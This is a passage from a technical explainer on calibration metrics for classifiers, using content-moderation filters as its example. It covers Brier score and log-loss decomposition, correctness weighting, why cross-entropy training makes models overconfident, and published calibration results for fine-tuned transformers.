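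Splitting the Brier score into its terms needs more care than computing the total. When nearly every message has its own confidence, nearly every group contains one message, its frequency is 0 or 1, and almost all of the Brier score is counted in the calibration term. Bins avoid this but introduce the biases already described for ECE. Ferrer and Ramos propose fitting a correction to the probabilities and measuring how much it lowers the average score, which they call the calibration loss. In the example, correcting 0.98 to 0.95 and 0.80 to 0.60 lowers the score by 0.0087, which matches the calibration term.

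The split also depends on how predictions are grouped. With two classes, scoring the confidence against correctness gives the same total as scoring the probability of "unsafe" against the true class, but the calibration term can differ. The earlier filter, which was right on 891 of 900 "98% safe" messages and 89 of 100 "98% unsafe" ones, has a Brier score of 0.0196 either way. Grouped by confidence, its calibration term is zero, because its underconfidence on the "safe" messages cancels its overconfidence on the "unsafe" ones. Grouping by the probability of "unsafe" puts these errors in separate groups, so the term rises to 0.0009.

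Ferrer and Ramos conclude that developers should judge finished classifiers by proper scores, and use calibration metrics only to find out whether a classifier needs correcting. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to earlier results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The unadjusted confidences had the best Brier score, while the methods meant to improve calibration had the best ECE. Estienne and colleagues attribute this conflict to a loss of discrimination, and would choose the system with the lower Brier score.

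That is sound advice for choosing between two systems, and it rules out the constant confidence. It is less helpful to a moderator who sees "98% safe" and wants to know whether 98% is too high. A Brier score of 0.0947 doesn't indicate that, but the calibration term and the reliability diagram do.

### Log loss and the Brier score as measures

Cross-entropy, or log loss, is also strictly proper. Like the Brier score, it splits into a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the refinement term is the entropy of the outcomes within each group. For the 1,000-message filter, log loss gives the same ranking as the Brier score, with 0.293 for the corrected version, 0.327 for the original and 0.367 for the constant confidence.

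The main difference between the two scores is in their treatment of confident mistakes. These are the penalties for a wrong answer in a two-class task:

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Log loss comes from the same average over decision thresholds, but with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Ferrer and Ramos scale the costs of mistakes differently, so that log loss has equal weights and the Brier score has weights that shrink as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Under both scalings, log loss gives extreme thresholds more relative weight than the Brier score does.

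The choice of score can change which classifier looks better. Suppose the filter's 800 confident answers had a confidence of 0.9999 instead of 0.98, with the same 40 errors. The Brier score would rise only from 0.0947 to 0.0960, still better than the constant confidence's score. The log loss would rise from 0.327 to 0.524, far worse than the constant confidence's 0.367. Both scores are strictly proper, so both would be lowest for the true probabilities, but they rank these two flawed filters differently.

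Estienne and colleagues prefer cross-entropy for this reason. They argue that in high-stakes uses, an extremely wrong probability should carry an extreme penalty. But a few examples can then dominate the average. If one of 1,000 test messages has the wrong label and the filter gives that label a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that message adds 0.046 to the log loss but at most 0.001 to the Brier score. Test labels for harmful content often involve judgement calls, so a developer who reports log loss should look at the messages that contribute most to it.

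With more than two classes, log loss uses only the probability of the right class, while the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Suppose the first of three classes is right. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give a Brier score of 0.50 and a log loss of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 give a Brier score of 0.454 and a log loss of 0.80. Lower is better for both scores, so the second forecast is better by the Brier score, although it gives the right class less probability, and the first is better by log loss. Neither ranking is wrong, but the Brier score's ranking may surprise a developer who cares mainly about the right class.

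### Accuracy and the comparison of models

A proper score combines calibration with discrimination, so an accurate model can score well despite poor calibration. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for text classification in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. They compared small and large fine-tuned language models with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that is usually well calibrated. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident, yet ECE and the Brier score sometimes indicated that they were better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues explain that when most predictions are correct, those correct predictions mask severe overconfidence on the errors.

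Suppose a filter gives every answer a confidence of 0.9999 and is right 99% of the time. Its confidence implies one error in 10,000 messages, but it makes 100. Its ECE is still only 0.0099, and its Brier score is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a calibrated confidence of 0.99. Understating the error rate by a factor of 100 therefore raises the Brier score by only 1%, so the objection is serious for accurate classifiers. Log loss is more sensitive here, rising from 0.056 to 0.092.

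Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, make a related argument about comparisons between models. They score confidence against correctness. If every answer has confidence c and the accuracy is a, then

$$\text{BS} = a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = c^2 + a(1-2c).$$

If two models always report the same confidence c, and c is above 0.5, the more accurate model gets a better Brier score. More generally, if two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, and the same distribution on their wrong ones, the Brier score is a linear function of accuracy.

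On the 1,000-message filter, the average penalty is 0.0058 for a right answer and 0.747 for a wrong one, so the 120 errors account for 95% of the total penalty. If accuracy rose from 88% to 95% and these two averages stayed the same, the Brier score would fall from 0.095 to 0.043, even though the filter would still be just as confident when it was wrong.

To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues compare models in three ways that control for accuracy. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Distribution alignment keeps all questions but reweights the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. Candidate alignment collects both models' answers and has each model judge all of them.

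They applied these comparisons to eight pairs of openly available language models, five sets of questions and three methods of obtaining a confidence. Each pair consisted of a larger and a smaller model, or of the same model with long reasoning and with less or no reasoning. Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed the original ranking. In 122 of these, the reversal also appeared in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. Reversals were generally much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

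One of the reversals involves two sizes of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with confidence stated in words. The 72-billion-parameter model was right 71.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.205, while the 7-billion-parameter model was right 41.4% of the time and scored 0.312. After reweighting to an accuracy of 41.4%, the larger model's score was 0.387, worse than the smaller model's.

Yang and colleagues read such reversals as evidence that ordinary scores overstate the calibration of stronger models, but that depends on the definition of calibration. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. By that definition, a model that is always 95% confident is better calibrated at 90% accuracy than at 70%, even if its "confidence behaviour" is the same in both cases, and the difference matters to users.

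Distribution alignment can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The corrected version of the 1,000-message filter has confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 and an ECE of zero. To match its accuracy to that of a model with 70% accuracy, the method multiplies the weight of each right answer by 0.70/0.88 and of each wrong answer by 0.30/0.12. The weighted accuracy of the two groups falls to 0.86 and 0.32, while their confidences stay the same, so the ECE rises to 0.147. If the less accurate model has an ECE of 0.05, it would now rank as better calibrated than the filter, although it was worse calibrated on the actual messages.

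The reversals show that we can't tell much about how two models behave on their mistakes from the difference in their ECE or Brier scores. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model is less confident when it is wrong can use the aligned comparisons, or report the average confidence on right and wrong answers separately. In the 1,000-message example, the average is 0.96 on right answers and 0.86 on wrong ones.

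### Weighting by correctness

Fonseca and colleagues' remedy is a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. By this measure, the language models they tested were substantially less well calibrated than by the standard metrics, a result consistent with the models' calibration curves.

A weight that depends on the outcome usually stops a score from being proper. Suppose a right answer has weight $w_1$, a wrong one has weight $w_0$, and the answer is right with probability q. The expected weighted penalty on a confidence of p is

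$$w_1\,q(1-p)^2 + w_0\,(1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$p^* = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}.$$

This equals q for every q only if the two weights are the same. If the right and wrong answers in a bin each carry half of the total weight, the bin's score is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is lowest at p = 0.5 whatever the accuracy. A bin with 95% accuracy would then score 0.45 at the calibrated confidence of 0.95, and a better 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5. Such a measure can highlight confident errors, but developers should not use it to select or train classifiers.

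Lerch and colleagues show the same effect in forecasts of extreme events. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the biased one. When they kept only the largest 5% of the outcomes, the best forecast had the larger error, 2.12 against 1.61. If people evaluate forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. Similarly, a measure that concentrates on wrong answers favours a classifier that always reports low confidence.

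Instance alignment and distribution alignment both select or weight cases by their outcomes, so neither gives a proper score. Candidate alignment does, because it applies the ordinary Brier score to a fixed pool of answers, and the best report for each answer is still the true probability that it is correct. However, it measures how well a model judges answers from several sources, while a classifier's users see only its confidence in its own answers.

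Correctness weights also appear in training. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model that learns to state a confidence for each claim in a long text. As training went on, correct claims came to dominate, and the ordinary Brier score encouraged high confidence everywhere. The remedy was to give the rarer label more weight, according to the formula

$$w(z) = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,\text{freq}(z)}}, \qquad \beta = 0.999,$$

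where freq(z) is the number of claims in the batch with label z. In a batch with 900 correct and 100 incorrect claims, an incorrect claim would weigh about 6.2 times as much as a correct one. The best confidence for claims that are right 90% of the time would then be about 0.59. The weights multiply the odds of being right by a constant, so a developer who knows them could reverse the shift after training.

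Weighting by class raises a similar problem. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports a "balanced Brier score" that averages the scores of the two outcome classes, which is a different quantity from Fonseca and colleagues' measure despite the similar name. Equal class weights favour probabilities that would be right only if both classes were equally common. If half of a test set is unsafe but only 2% of real traffic is, weights that reduce the unsafe class's share to 2% make the score proper for the real traffic, provided that messages within each class are similar in both. Ferrer and Ramos recommend this kind of adjustment when the class mix in the test data differs from the one expected in use.

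A developer can also emphasise certain cases while keeping the scoring rule proper. Weights that depend only on the message, such as double weight for messages from children's accounts, leave the best forecast for each message unchanged, as do nonnegative weights on decision thresholds. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends proper weighted rules as a valid way to focus on a region of interest. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) adds that a weighted and an unweighted rule can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even when both are proper, so a developer should choose the weights before seeing the results. If confident errors are the main worry for a filter, the developer should give more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, as log loss already does.

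## Why cross-entropy training produces overconfident probabilities

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss would be calibrated, but many classifiers trained on cross-entropy are overconfident. The expected loss is an average over every message the filter might receive, while training lowers the average over a fixed set of labelled examples. A large network can reduce its loss on those examples almost to zero in ways that raise its loss on new messages.

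### One label per message

Suppose ten moderators read the same message and seven call it unsafe. If the training set included all ten verdicts, the cross-entropy for this message would be lowest when p, the predicted probability of "unsafe", is 0.7, which corresponds to a logit difference of 0.85. Most training sets include only one verdict. If it is "unsafe", the target is 1 for that class and 0 for the other, which is known as a one-hot label. The loss is then −log p, which is lowest at p = 1.

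A small model can't distinguish between all the training messages. If it can't tell the messages in some group apart, and 70% of them are labelled "unsafe", it minimises its training loss by giving each one a 0.7 probability of being unsafe. A network with billions of parameters can distinguish nearly any two training messages, so it can fit each label, including labels that are wrong or that another moderator would dispute. It can then lower its loss further by moving the probability towards 1 for the messages labelled "unsafe" and towards 0 for the rest.

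### Why larger logits lower the training loss

With two classes, let the margin m be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the other. The loss for one example and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \ell'(m) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The prediction is right whenever the margin m is above zero, but increasing m always lowers the loss because the slope is negative at every m. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, for any number of classes, once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction.

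A network with a classification head can scale up its logits by enlarging the head's weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) examined small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the dominant direction of their weight updates only scaled up the logits.

On new messages, larger logits help some predictions and hurt others. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, separate the scale of the logits from their direction. Write each logit as $z_k = \gamma f_k$, where γ is a scale shared by all examples. If only γ changes, the loss on an example with the right class y changes at the rate

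$$\frac{d\ell}{d\gamma} = \sum_k p_k f_k - f_y.$$

The sum is the average of the scaled-down logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the right class has the highest logit, $f_y$ is above this average and the loss falls as γ grows. If a wrong class $k$ has the highest logit, it receives nearly all the probability once γ is large. The loss then rises at an almost constant rate of about $f_k - f_y$.

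### The cost of a larger margin

Consider a two-class filter that is 95% accurate on new messages and always has the same logit difference m between its chosen class and the other. The margin is then m for right answers and −m for wrong ones, so the average test log loss is

$$0.95\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.05\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.05\,m.$$

If the filter gets every training example right with the same logit difference, its training loss is only the first term, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

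| Logit difference m | Confidence | Training loss | Test log loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 95% |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.257 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.400 | 95% |

The test loss is lowest at m = log 19, or about 2.94, where the confidence equals the accuracy. The training loss has no minimum and keeps falling as m grows. As m goes from 2.94 to 8, the training loss falls by only 0.05, while the test loss doubles because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 3.0 to 8.0, which far outweighs the gain on the right ones. At m = 8, the filter makes 150 errors in 3,000 messages, although its confidence implies about one.

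This filter is almost perfectly calibrated on its training set, where its confidence is 0.9997 and its accuracy is 100%. Because it makes no errors on that set, training cannot teach it that its accuracy on new messages is only 95%.

### How quickly the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate without errors. They proved that after t steps of gradient descent, the weights are approximately

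$$\mathbf{w}(t) \approx \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed vector that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The logarithm comes from the slope of the loss. At large margins the slope is about −e⁻ᵐ, so m grows at a rate proportional to e⁻ᵐ, and the solution of that equation grows like log t. Ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the margin of the training examples nearest the boundary.

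The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The validation loss, measured on held-out examples, eventually grows at least in proportion to log t if $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ misclassifies even one of them. Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Epoch (pass through the training data) | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
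| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the validation error to decide when to stop training, because a rising validation loss does not mean that the model is getting worse. This is reasonable if only the predicted class matters, but for anyone who relies on the probabilities, the model at epoch 4,000 is worse than the one at epoch 50, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

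The theorem covers linear classifiers and plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and is common in language-model training, can converge to a different direction from $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$. But cross-entropy is positive at every finite margin, so any optimiser that drives the training loss to zero must make the margins grow without limit.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared loss on logits has a finite target. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares the two losses in small networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual training algorithm. The average size of the logit vector was 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error. This result does not directly apply to Brier loss, because a softmax probability reaches 1 only when the logit differences are infinite.

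### Training curves of image classifiers

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test log loss of a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes. Both dropped immediately when they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%. They describe this as overfitting to the log loss without overfitting in accuracy, and suggest that the network becomes more accurate at the expense of good probability estimates.

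Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined correct and incorrect predictions separately. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and reduced the learning rate after epochs 150 and 250. The average test log loss and the ECE both rose markedly after epoch 150. The whole increase in log loss came from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The predicted distributions became more concentrated throughout training for both groups, so the network grew more confident in its mistakes.

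This matches the worked example, where larger logits reduce the loss slightly on right answers and increase it a lot on wrong ones. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the last layer's weights in networks trained with cross-entropy and with focal loss, which reduces the contribution of examples that the network already classifies confidently. The cross-entropy network's weights started out smaller than those of the focal-loss networks but overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, when the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

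Li and colleagues found the same divergence in artificial data with no wrong labels. They built examples from features shared by many examples and features unique to one, then fine-tuned a pretrained image network on about 1,843 of them. The validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 6 and 11. By the end of training at epoch 25, the average validation loss had risen from 0.90 to 2.56, while the average validation accuracy had risen from 58.7% to 64.3%. Growing logits can produce this pattern, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the increase in loss came from the scale of the logits and how much from changes in their direction.

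Mukhoti and colleagues tested early stopping as a remedy, choosing the cross-entropy network's checkpoint by its ECE on validation data. This improved the test ECE but significantly increased the test error. The later epochs improve accuracy but worsen calibration, so no single stopping point is best for both.

### Capacity, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues also found that the ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially as they added layers to a network or made its layers wider, even though both changes can reduce the classification error. They argue that a network with more capacity can reach a lower training loss, and that once it classifies nearly all training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident.

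Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values over each batch of training examples, also made calibration worse. In a six-layer network it raised the ECE while slightly improving accuracy, and the effect remained at both high and low learning rates. Guo and colleagues could not say exactly how it affects the final probabilities.

More weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration. In a 110-layer network, the ECE kept falling as they increased the penalty well beyond the level that gave the best accuracy. The growth of the logits offers a plausible reason. Suppose a single weight equals the margin m, and training minimises

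$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2.$$

The minimum is now finite. With λ = 0.0001 it is at m = 6.6, a confidence of 0.9987, and with λ = 0.0085 it is at m = 2.94, a confidence of 0.95. But the stronger penalty gives the right confidence only because the network in this example is 95% accurate on new messages. A developer can't measure that accuracy on training examples the network already gets right, and so needs held-out data to choose λ.

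Guo and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in their experiments, but accuracy and training speed also changed. They do not claim that capacity, normalisation or weak weight decay causes overconfidence.

### Weaker trends in newer image models

These results suggested that larger and more accurate networks would keep becoming less calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. The best included MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design of language models to images. Neither uses convolutions, the standard building block of earlier image classifiers.

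Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but had somewhat higher calibration error. On images unlike the training data, such as blurred or pixelated photographs, larger models were better calibrated. Size and pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration between families, so Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is an important factor.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent image models are often underconfident on data like their training data. As the test images became more distorted, the models' accuracy fell, but so did their ECE. An underconfident model's accuracy is higher than its confidence, so a drop in accuracy can narrow the gap. Cross-entropy training therefore does not always produce overconfidence, and any explanation has to account for the well-calibrated models too.

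### The post-processing gap

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a miscalibrated classifier can be improved simply by adjusting its scores. If only 90% of the messages that a filter marks "98% safe" are safe, replacing every 0.98 with 0.90 lowers the filter's expected loss. If the filter is perfectly calibrated, no adjustment based on its score alone can lower the expected value of any proper loss. For a strictly proper loss, the converse also holds, so a filter that no such adjustment can improve is perfectly calibrated.

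To extend this to imperfect calibration, they define the post-processing gap, the largest reduction in expected squared error that a slowly changing adjustment η can achieve:

$$\text{pGap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] - \min_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p+\eta(p)-y)^2\bigr].$$

Here p is the predicted probability and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The adjustments at two scores may differ by no more than the scores themselves do, and the adjusted probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. This speed limit matches the one on the test functions in smooth calibration error, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that

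$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

The first inequality has a short proof. Let w be the test function that gives the smooth calibration error, and call that error β. Moving each prediction from p to p + βw(p) changes the expected squared error by

$$-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[w(p)^2] \le -\beta^2,$$

because w is always between −1 and 1. If a result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end can only reduce the error. A classifier with a smooth calibration error of β can therefore always reduce its squared error by at least β².

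The 95%-accurate filter with m = 8 achieves exactly this minimum. Its smooth calibration error is 0.0497, with confidence as p and correctness as y. Lowering every confidence to 0.95 reduces the Brier score from 0.0500 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.0025, which is the square of 0.0497.

For cross-entropy, the theorem uses adjustments that shift the logit, instead of the probability, by at most 4. The smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half the gap. For instance, if no permitted adjustment lowers the expected cross-entropy by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

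Given these theorems, whether a network is well calibrated depends on whether training leaves such easy improvements unused. A deep network can represent a smooth adjustment of its output with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have small gaps, though they describe this step as informal. They also prove a version for training that minimises the expected squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity. If every permitted adjustment raises the complexity by at most one unit and produces a model that training could have chosen, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

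The choice of model affects calibration, as logistic regression shows. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x, and two classes. In the first class, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in the second, between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, so even the curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. A suitable adjustment would improve it, but the result would no longer be a logistic regression.

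### From expected loss to training data

These results concern the expected loss on new data. On its training set, the filter with m = 8 has almost no post-processing gap, because it is nearly certain and always right. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training data and new data to explain why older image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets completely, so minimising the training loss was very different from minimising the test loss. Newer models train on such large datasets that the two are almost the same.

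Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one model family pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More pretraining data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration, which counts against the idea that pretraining data alone produces calibration. But they had fine-tuned every version on the same 1.3 million images, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of more fine-tuning data.

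Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the theory to finite training sets. They study two-class models trained with a squared penalty on the model's size, as in weight decay. For a kernel model, which predicts from similarities to the training examples, one of their bounds has the form

$$\text{smCE} \le \sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}} + \frac{6(3\Lambda+2)}{\sqrt{n\lambda}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

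Here λ is the penalty's strength, err measures how far training stopped from the best solution, Λ is the largest possible similarity, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term limits the calibration error on the training set, and the others limit how much worse it can be on new data. A stronger penalty raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best λ is an intermediate value. Fujisawa and Futami saw this pattern in experiments on artificial data, where one kernel method had high smooth calibration error at both very small and very large λ.

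The bound is too loose to guarantee that a real filter is well calibrated. With Λ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the first two terms add up to at least 1.09 for any λ, while smooth calibration error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the sum of those two terms to 0.1 would take about 144 million examples.

The proof also assumes that any slow adjustment of a model in the class produces another model in the class. Fujisawa and Futami show that this assumption holds for one common kernel when the input is a single number, but fails when there are several inputs. They give a weaker bound for cases where it fails. A fine-tuned transformer is not a kernel model, so neither bound applies to it directly.

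### Calibration in base language models

Language-model pretraining comes closer to the theory's conditions because the dataset is enormous and the model typically sees most of the text only once or a few times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the post-processing argument to explain why base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, are often calibrated.

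Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its test loss by giving less probability to every wording of its preferred answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected cross-entropy.

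The rest of their explanation is a conjecture supported by partial results. They assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn, and argue that an adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. They therefore predict that calibration should hold when base models answer directly, but may fail after training on rewards or preferences, or when the model reasons at length before answering.

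In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, regardless of size. Many models with further training were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right even when it made up only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers.

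Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained on cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version with additional training on preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on cross-entropy therefore does not always destroy calibration. But the result may not apply to filters, because this fine-tuning was general instruction training, and a filter's developer may use a much smaller training set and repeat it many times.

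### Why small fine-tuning sets are different

A model with billions of parameters can completely fit a training set as small as Llama Guard's if trained long enough, and then the training loss is no longer a good guide to the test loss.

Overconfidence develops when training starts to repeat examples. During the first pass, every message is new to the model, so the loss on each batch is a fair estimate of the loss on new messages. If the 95%-accurate filter has reached m = 8, it misclassifies 5% of the messages in a fresh batch, and the average slope of the loss is 0.05 − 0.0003, or about +0.05. The next update therefore tends to make the logits smaller. On repeated messages that the filter has already learned to classify correctly, the slope is −0.0003, so the update makes the logits slightly larger, and there are no errors to offset the increase.

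In 90 runs across six standard language tasks, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT-related text classifiers in full and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 classifier with LoRA. On average, training accuracy exceeded validation accuracy by 12.4 percentage points near the second epoch and by 16.7 points at the tenth. If a model were calibrated on its training set and equally confident on new texts, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy on those texts by the same amount. Models are usually somewhat less confident on new texts, so the actual overconfidence should be smaller.

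Weight decay, fewer epochs and larger training sets can limit this growth, but a developer who tunes them only for accuracy may not notice the problem. Li and colleagues, for example, chose their learning rates by accuracy on held-out examples. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves accuracy unchanged, so accuracy cannot distinguish a filter with m = 2.94 from one with m = 8.

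## How well calibrated fine-tuned transformers are

Published calibration measurements of fine-tuned language models vary widely. Some classifiers have an ECE below 1%, while others are almost certain of every answer and wrong about a third of the time. The studies differ in their starting models, training sets, test data and methods for turning a model's output into class probabilities. The early measurements below come from models with a classification head.

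### Classification heads on BERT and RoBERTa

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, on three tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions posted on Quora mean the same thing. In SWAG, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a situation. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the results.

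On test data from the same source as the training data, BERT's ECE was between 2.5 and 2.7%, and RoBERTa's was between 1.8 and 2.3%. The same models had higher ECEs on data from other sources. On sentence pairs from several other genres (MNLI), the ECE was 7.0% for BERT and 3.6% for RoBERTa. On pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB), it was about 9% for both. It was highest on HellaSWAG, a version of the continuation task whose examples exploit weaknesses of pretrained models, where BERT's accuracy fell from 79% to 34% and its ECE rose to 12.6%.

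These models have 110 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. The results were a surprise at the time because Guo and colleagues had found that larger image networks were less well calibrated, and BERT is far larger than the two older text models in the comparison, which had no transformer pretraining. The smaller of those two, with 382,000 parameters, had an ECE of only 1.0% on SNLI, but 6.0% on SWAG and 40.4% on HellaSWAG. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) summarizes the early work on BERT and RoBERTa as showing that they are less miscalibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues tested, but still have room for improvement.

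The best temperature for each dataset roughly indicates how oversized the logits were. On data like the training data, it was between 0.99 and 1.39, so the logits needed little or no shrinking. On HellaSWAG, it was 2.77 for RoBERTa and 3.61 for BERT. A developer with only SWAG data would not find the value of 3.61, because BERT's best temperature on SWAG was 0.99. Applying 0.99 to HellaSWAG left BERT's ECE at 12.8%.

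Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the right class to 0.9 instead of 1 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1%, but it raised the ECE of both models on the three original test sets to between 6 and 10%. Smoothing discourages high confidence on every input, which helps where a model is overconfident but probably makes it underconfident where its probabilities were already about right.

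### Keeping what the model learned in pretraining

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning damages calibration the model already has. They first tested RoBERTa on its pretraining task, guessing hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was 3.9% on Wikipedia text and between 2.7% and 7.5% on the six datasets that Desai and Durrett used. Hiding half the words raised these figures only slightly.

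They then fine-tuned the model on the Quora questions and tracked its average confidence on three kinds of text: other Quora questions, tweets, and Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task. Confidence rose on all three during training and was highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it came close to 100% after three passes through the training data. Those passages have no right label, so calibration isn't defined for them. But people can send a message filter any kind of text, so near-certainty about text unlike any training example is a bad sign.

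If forgetting causes the problem, methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state should help. He and colleagues tested several, including LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights. Their own method, joint learning, continues the word-guessing task during fine-tuning by adding its loss to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{words}}$$

One version hides words in the task's own texts. Another hides words in Wikipedia text and trains the model to match the original model's predictions instead of the actual words. The table gives the ECE in percent, with each unfamiliar test set to the right of the related training task.

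| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | Twitter-PPDB | SWAG | Hella-SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| LoRA | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Joint learning, task text | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
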